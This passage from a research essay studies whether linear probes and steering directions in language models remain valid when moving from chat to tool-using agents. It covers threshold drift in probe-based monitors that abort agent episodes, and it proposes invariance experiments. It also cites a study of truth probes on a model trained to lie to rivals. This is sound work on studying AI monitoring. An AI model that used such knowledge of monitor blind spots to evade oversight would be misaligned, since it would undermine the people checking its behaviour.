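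The upper ends of the fitted curves were nearly the same in the two settings, so the directions still worked in the agent. The difference was mainly in the strength needed for a given effect. In all five cases that Pinto compared, shifting the curve along the strength axis explained the difference better than scaling the effect, though this held in only four under the stricter rule. A comparison at one strength can therefore mislead. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent ranged from 0.84 to 10 times the effect in chat, depending on the strength.

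The web study's steering results look partly similar. Steering at strength 20 with the numbered list fixed about as many errors as steering at strength 10 with JSON. But at strength 40, steering broke 7.0% of valid actions in both formats and fixed fewer errors with the numbered list than with JSON, so a difference in the strength each format needs can't fully explain the results.

Pinto also measured the length of the activation vectors and their angle to the steering direction, both of which would affect a probe directly. In five cases, the vectors were shorter in the agent, at 86 to 91% of their length in chat. The angle also changed, even before any steering. In Llama, its cosine was −0.328 in chat and −0.175 in the agent. Neither difference explained the changes in steering strength. Shorter activations, for instance, should have made every model easier to steer, but Llama became harder.

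For a probe that reads along the same direction, the two changes combine. If d is the direction at unit length, the reading without an offset is

d · h = |h| cos θ

where θ is the angle between h and d. Take the length of Llama's activation in chat as 1, which makes it about 0.89 in the agent. The average reading is then −0.328 in chat and 0.89 × −0.175 ≈ −0.156 in the agent. If a developer had set an alarm at −0.2 using chat data, the average agent prompt would set it off, even though nobody had steered the model or asked it for anything unusual.

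This rough calculation from averages suggests that a probe's threshold may not carry over from chat to an agent, though Pinto tested steering directions rather than trained probes. It doesn't show whether the ranking of prompts would change, which depends on whether their readings all move by a similar amount.

### Losing the threshold or losing the ranking

Suppose a probe scores four runs, two of which will fail, and a monitor raises an alarm above a threshold of 2. Here are the scores in the original setting and after two possible changes:

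| Run | Original setting | Every score falls by 2.5 | The order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails) | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B (fails) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (succeeds) | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| D (succeeds) | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Failures caught | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| False alarms | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

When every score falls by 2.5, the probe's scores are no longer calibrated to the threshold, so the monitor misses both failures even though the AUROC is still perfect. Lowering the threshold by the same amount, to −0.5, fixes this completely. More generally, if each score s becomes ks + c, with k > 0, the threshold τ should become kτ + c. A developer can estimate the new threshold from a modest number of labelled runs in the new setting.

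Changing the threshold can't fix the last column, because any threshold low enough to catch run B also raises a false alarm for run C. The developer needs a new direction, which requires enough labelled runs to train a new probe.

A calibration problem can also become a ranking problem when one monitor handles several settings. If the four original runs are pooled with the four lower-scoring runs, the successful run C from the original setting scores 1, higher than the failing run B from the other setting, which scores 0.5. The probe then ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly instead of all 16, for an AUROC of 0.94. A larger shift or more overlap between the scores would reduce the AUROC further. Using a separate threshold for each setting avoids this if the monitor can identify the setting.

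The threshold matters most when a monitor acts without human review. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a system that applies a linear probe in each of an agent's first few rounds and aborts the episode if the score exceeds a calibrated threshold for that round. False alarms accumulate because an episode must pass every check to finish. With five independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 1% at each, the system would abort about 4.9% of the episodes that would have succeeded. If a new prompt format raised the rate to 2% per check, the system would abort about 9.6% of them.

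Some value probes are more vulnerable to such shifts than others. Sun and Kazakov's dependency probe scores each pair of calls and compares the score with a threshold. If a new format adds the same vector f to every activation, every pair's score changes by the same amount, and the decoded graph may gain or lose many links at once.

Luo and colleagues' WebShop probe compares two products on the same page, so a shared shift cancels:

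w · (h_A + f) − w · (h_B + f) = w · (h_A − h_B)

Their Grid probe has no such protection, because it reads all four moves from one activation with four different sets of weights. The same f can raise the estimate for "up" more than for "right" and change which move looks best. For a preference probe, a uniform shift wouldn't affect the ranking of tasks within one setting. But if a developer compared the probe's readings for the same task in chat and in a tool-using agent, the shift could look like a change in the model's preferences.

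## Experiments that would establish invariance

A new format can shift all of a probe's scores, scramble their order or leave them unchanged, and Sun and Kazakov's swap test couldn't have distinguished these outcomes. A better study, which nobody has yet run, could keep their retail agent and probe but change most of the rest of the design. It would combine controls from experiments on other probes with older methods for testing language software and psychological questionnaires.

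The basic plan comes from CheckList, a method that *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced for testing language software. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a program that classifies the sentiment of a review should give the same answer when the review names a different city. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Neither test requires knowing the correct answer, only predicting how the two answers should compare. *Beyond Value* (2022) adapted the method to reinforcement-learning agents that plan, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted it to language models that learn from examples in their prompts.

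A probe study needs both kinds of test. A tool-using agent may replan after its input changes, so the experimenter also has to work out the correct probe reading again.

### The claim and the margin

The study should state its main claim in advance: that the probe's reading doesn't change, that its accuracy doesn't fall, or that the model's representation doesn't change. In the worked example, the main claim is that the reading doesn't change. When an ID changes but a later call still uses it, the probe's score for that link should change by no more than a margin δ.

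The experimenter can work out δ from the clean runs. The probe reports a link when its score crosses a threshold. Suppose 2% of pairs of calls score within 0.3 of this threshold. A change that moves every score by 0.3 or less can then alter the probe's report for at most those 2%. A developer who could tolerate that would set δ at 0.3. The study also needs a limit, such as 5%, on the share of readings that may move by more than δ.

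Each task would contribute one reading, the score for the link whose ID changed, so long runs wouldn't count more than short ones. The probe should be trained on the strict labels, because call order alone predicts them much less well than it predicts the text-match labels.

### A ladder of changes

Most of the IDs in the original swap test had no later use. To avoid this, the experimenter would look through each clean run for IDs that a later call copies from an earlier result, and pick one of them at random. Every task would then test the claim. The changes to the chosen ID would come in five steps:

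| Step | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A few characters | yusuf_rossi_9620 becomes yusuf_rossi_9437 | The ID looks valid but probably matches no customer |
| Another valid ID | It becomes emma_larsen_4175 (an invented example) | The ID belongs to someone else |
| An ID of the wrong type | An order number replaces the user ID | The format is wrong for the field |
| A different record | Every field describes another customer | Most of the text changes |
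| A contradictory record | The name belongs to one customer and the address to another | The record conflicts with itself |

Each step needs three measurements of its size. Edit distance is the simplest, at 3 characters for the first example and 14 for the second. Another is the model's surprise at the altered result:

surprise = −Σ log₂ P(token | all the text before it)

The sum runs over the tokens in the result. The model should assign about the same probability to any random digits, so the first step may hardly change the sum. But user IDs in these tasks contain the customer's name, so another customer's ID should be improbable to a model that has just read a different name.

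The last measurement is how far the activation moves. If its length R stays about the same and it turns by an angle θ, then

|h(T(x)) − h(x)| ≈ 2R sin(θ/2)

David and colleagues compared such angles with the average angle between unrelated prompts, which was 34.6° in the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A typo ten tokens before the reading point turned the activation by 4.7°, or 14% of that average. Changing a question mark to a slash just before the reading point turned it by 26.4°, or 76%. Both edits change one character, so their edit distance is the same.

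For the retail agent, the comparison could be the average angle between activations at similar calls in different episodes. Clean reruns would show how much the activation moves when nothing has changed. The shift may be larger than in the original test, because the new ID would appear in the later call only a few tokens before where the probe reads. The experimenter would measure all five steps in a pilot on separate tasks, then fix their order from smallest shift to largest.

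### A matched positive control

In a replay with fixed actions, the experimenter controls both the lookup's result and the later call. Either one can contain the original ID or the new one:

| ID in the lookup's result | ID in the later call | Does the later call use the result? | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Yes | High |
| New | New | Yes | Unchanged |
| New | Original | No | Lower |
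| Original | New | No | Lower |

The last two rows break the link and serve as positive controls. They edit the ID in one place, while the intact swap edits it in two, so if they move the reading more, the size of the edit can't be the reason. In the original study, edit size could have explained the effect of the emptied result, which removed far more text than the swap changed. The experimenter would have to check that the ID left in the later call doesn't also appear in another result or in the customer's messages, since the model could have taken it from there.

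A probe that read only call order would give the same score in all four rows, so it would pass the invariance test but fail the positive control.

Each run also needs a sham edit, which changes an ID that no later call uses in the same result. If sham edits move the reading as much as intact swaps do, the probe is reacting to edits in general rather than to a change in the ID it should ignore.

Breaking the link between two targets that usually agree could also improve a probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can go wrong when two possible targets always agree in training. In the paper's game, a model receives a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either one.

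In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two targets may not explain all of the improvement.

In the retail runs, the order of calls often matches the real dependency between them. Breaking a link removes the dependency but keeps the order. The study should therefore test two frozen probes, one trained only on ordinary runs and one also trained on broken links from other tasks.

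### Replays and free runs

Before attributing any change in a probe's scores to an edit, the experimenter should confirm that replaying identical text gives identical scores.

In a second set of runs, the agent would continue freely after the edit. If it replans, the original reference graph is no longer the right standard. The experimenter would apply the strict labelling rule to the calls the agent made, then count the links the probe got wrong. This tests the probe's accuracy rather than its stability. Each task also needs clean reruns from the same point with new random seeds. The claim would be that the probe's error count in the edited runs exceeds its count in the clean reruns by less than the margin.

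Within each set of runs, the edits, sham edits, reruns and positive controls all need the same measure. For replays, the measure is whether the link's score moved by more than δ. For free runs, it is the number of wrong links.

Counting the wrong links in a decoded graph can work well when the reference graph changes. When Sun and Kazakov compared their decoded graphs with scrambled reference graphs, the distance rose (d = 0.84). If the reference were rebuilt for each run, emptying the result would also be a useful control, because an accurate probe should then decode a different graph but make no more errors than before.

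### Frozen, recalibrated and refitted probes

If the frozen probe does worse after a change, the experimenter needs to know whether the activations still contain the information. It would help to fit a second probe on altered runs and score both probes on original and altered runs, as in the two-by-two test of truth probes.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared a frozen probe with one refitted at each stage of a model's reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the refitted probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. According to the paper, this doesn't show how much of the loss came from a rotated direction and how much from missing information.

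Refitting can also make a probe fail where a frozen probe works. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt and refitted a truth probe on the ally trials for each one. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the variant where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on new ally trials. On a different task, where the model had to infer the bit, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 and refitted probes reached 1.000. A study should report results for both frozen and refitted probes, and the refitting data should include broken links.

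A probe may also need only a new threshold. Psychologists meet a similar problem when they give one test to different groups. A maths question about baseball may be harder for pupils who don't know the game, even if they are just as good at maths. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. For a probe, a simple version of this writes the score under change g as

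s = a_g + c_g v + e

where v is 1 for a real link and 0 otherwise, and e is noise. If c_g is the same for every change, the average gap between linked and unlinked pairs stays the same. If a_g is the same too, the average scores of both groups stay where they were relative to the threshold. When only a_g changes, a new threshold is enough, so the experimenter should try one before concluding that the probe needs retraining.

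Models' rankings often stay stable when their scores change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) measured the cultural values of language models through choices between two reasonable actions. The models kept broadly the same order across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Comparing two models under the same conditions could therefore be valid even when comparing scores from different conditions is not.

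### Changes of coordinates

A model's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary. An engineer can rotate every activation and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, argues that a measurement meant to describe the model should also stay the same. If X holds the activations and R is such a rotation, a measurement M should satisfy

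M(XR) = M(X)

Karasan tested a method that counts the important dimensions in a set of activations by comparing the real data with copies in which the values in each column are shuffled. Rotating the data changes the values in each column, so it also changes the shuffled copies. In one test, rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the spread of the data along its main directions stayed the same. Rerunning the method with new random seeds changed none of the 1,200 decisions based on it, so chance wasn't the cause. Scores built to be unaffected by rotation stayed the same and separated the two kinds of text about as well.

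A linear probe can give the same scores after its activations are rotated. If a rotation R changes every activation h to Rh and the weights w to Rw, the score is unchanged because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h, and so is any penalty on the length of w. But Sun and Kazakov standardised each entry of the activation before fitting their probe, and that step depends on the axes. An experimenter could randomly rotate the recorded activations, refit the probe and check whether the conclusions still hold, without running the language model again.

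Comparisons between models need more care. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift them. The weights of a probe f for one model would have to change for the other, but the new probe f′ should give every input the same score:

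f′(h′(x)) = f(h(x))

A frozen probe can therefore fail after further training even though the model still carries the same information in new coordinates. Changing only the input can't cause this problem, because the model's weights stay the same. Stretching the coordinates also changes angles, so a study of several models should compare their probes' readings and accuracy rather than the angles between the probes' directions.

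### The number of tasks

If at most four of 181 tasks failed in the replay, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of readings move by more than δ. If the true failure rate were 1%, each step would pass about 96% of the time, and all five would pass about 83% of the time if their results were independent. With 59 tasks, a step could pass only if none failed, which would happen 55% of the time at the same failure rate.

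The experimenter would test the steps in their fixed order and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% level, while the chance of any false claim of invariance stays at or below 5%.

Free runs need more tasks because they vary more. If exposed runs vary as much as the runs in the original swap test, and an edit in fact adds no wrong links, it would take about 170 tasks to show for one step that the edit adds less than half a wrong link per run. An 80% chance that all five steps pass would take about 300 tasks.

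The 105 retail runs are too few for this, but larger benchmarks exist. Sun and Kazakov replayed 400 tasks from ComplexFuncBench and ran 994 from ToolHop, another benchmark of multi-step tool use. Their whole project took 300 to 340 GPU hours.

Adding tasks is better than repeating the same ones. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis of measurement error in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. They give about 50 as the usual minimum number of groups for statistical methods that correct for grouped data. The number of groups matters if the study is meant to apply to new kinds of task, because 300 tasks built from only ten templates would provide little evidence about tasks built from other templates.

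### Pushing the activations

A probe's reading could stay stable even if the model no longer used the probe's direction in the same way. To test for this, the experimenter would push activations along the direction at several strengths, in both the original and the altered runs, and compare the effects. The controls would be pushes of equal size in random and scrambled directions, which Luo and colleagues also used.

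The dependency probe isn't a good subject for this test. When Sun and Kazakov replaced activations at layer 57 with those from another episode, the reading at a later call moved towards that episode in 70 of 80 cases, but by only 0.0082 on average. At layer 41, the average movement was in the wrong direction. An experimenter could check whether the small layer 57 effect on the later reading persists after an ID swap, but there is no known effect on behaviour to compare.

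The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma would be much more informative, because pushes along it almost completely determined the model's choices. If a new tool result made the same pushes ineffective without changing the readings or the choices, the model's use of that direction would have changed.

However, the strength of such an effect can't be used to choose between probes. In one of Jayabahu's tests, on trials where the bit was 1, pushing a model along the direction that read the truth better moved its rate of truthful answers between 0.365 and 0.524, while pushing it along the direction that read the truth worse moved the rate between 0.161 and 0.929.

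### Action values and preferences

For quantities such as action values, one measure can cover both kinds of change. The error after a change T is

error = [s(T(x)) − s(x)] − [v(T(x)) − v(x)]

where s is the reading and v is the true value. If the true value stays the same, the reading should too. If the true value falls by two, the reading should also fall by two. About half of the changes should be of each kind:

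| Probe | Change that should leave the reading alone | Change that should move it |
|---|---|---|
| Action value in Grid | Block a cell that lies on none of the shortest routes | Block a cell that every shortest route after one of the moves needs |
| Action value in WebShop | Give a product a new ID everywhere | Change its colour so that it no longer fits the request |
| Preference | Reword a task without changing how often the model chooses it | Add an instruction that makes the model choose it less often |

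A grid task would be the easiest place to start, because the experimenter can calculate the new values exactly. The experimenter could make progressively larger changes to the input, first blocking one cell, then rewriting the list of cells as sentences, and finally presenting a larger map in a new format.

WebShop's values are much noisier. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, measuring the change in a product's value to within 0.05 with 90% confidence would take about 350 continuations of each version, rather than 40. Averaging over many products would reduce the number needed per product, but would not show which individual readings were wrong.

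A preference study has to stop the agent at the same point in each version of the input and measure its choices between tasks again, even after changes that seem harmless. A matched instruction that shouldn't alter the preference is also useful. Gilg and colleagues used such a control for their evil persona and showed that a persona prompt alone didn't reverse the readings for harmful and harmless tasks.

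Choices between jobs can't reveal every change in preference. In the formula that Gilg and colleagues used, a choice between two jobs depends only on the difference between their utilities. If a long argument with a customer lowered the utility of every job by the same amount, the model's choices would stay the same. A preference probe's readings might all fall, and we couldn't tell from the choices whether the model actually liked the jobs less.

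Psychologists compare groups using anchor items, questions they assume work the same way in every group. An agent study could include a fixed alternative, such as ending the session, and assume its value to the model stays constant across contexts. Without an anchor, researchers can test only the differences in value between jobs offered in the same context.

### The range of a claim

Testing a finite set of changes cannot prove that a probe is invariant to all possible changes. A probe could pass every test that swaps IDs made of letters and digits, but fail when an ID contains Chinese characters. Testing more tasks gives better evidence about the same kinds of change, but little about new ones. Even if the five steps were a random sample of the kinds of change that matter, passing all five would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 45% of those kinds.

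There is one guarantee that covers every possible input. For a linear probe,

|s(T(x)) − s(x)| ≤ |w| × |h(T(x)) − h(x)|

so a change that moves the activation by less than δ/|w| can't move the reading by more than δ. It has little practical use for large changes. They will often move the activation further than this, and anyone who has recorded both activations can calculate the two readings directly.

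A claim of invariance should therefore name the model, the probe, the tasks, the format, the kinds of change and the largest shift tested. For example, a study might conclude that swapping one valid user ID for another in Qwen3-32B's retail episodes moves fewer than 5% of the affected readings by more than 0.3. The permitted conclusion depends on the whole pattern of results:

| Swaps that keep the link | Swaps that break the link | Other results | Permitted conclusion |
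|---|---|---|---|
| Within the margin at every step | Reading falls | No meaningful rise in errors in free runs | The reading and the probe's accuracy are invariant over the tested range |
| Within the margin at every step | Reading falls | Pushes along the direction also have the same effect as before | The model's use of this direction is also stable, though its wider representation may not be |
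| Within the margin at every step | Reading falls | Errors rise in free runs | The reading withstands the edit, but the probe is less accurate when the agent can replan |
| Within the margin only at the smaller steps | Reading falls | Any | The reading is invariant up to the last step that passed |
| Within the margin | Reading stays the same | Any | The probe probably reads something else, such as call order |
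| Outside the margin, with all scores shifted equally | Reading falls by the usual amount | A new threshold restores accuracy | The ranking is invariant, but the threshold isn't |
| Outside the margin | Any | Sham edits move the reading as much | The probe is sensitive to edits in general |
| Outside the margin | Any | A refitted probe is accurate and the frozen one isn't, even with a new threshold | The information is still linearly readable, but the frozen probe is no longer valid |
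| Outside the margin | Any | Neither probe is accurate | The information may be gone, or reading it may take more data or a non-linear probe |
| Too uncertain to place inside or outside the margin | Any | Any | Inconclusive |
| Within the margin | Too uncertain to tell whether the reading falls | Any | Inconclusive |
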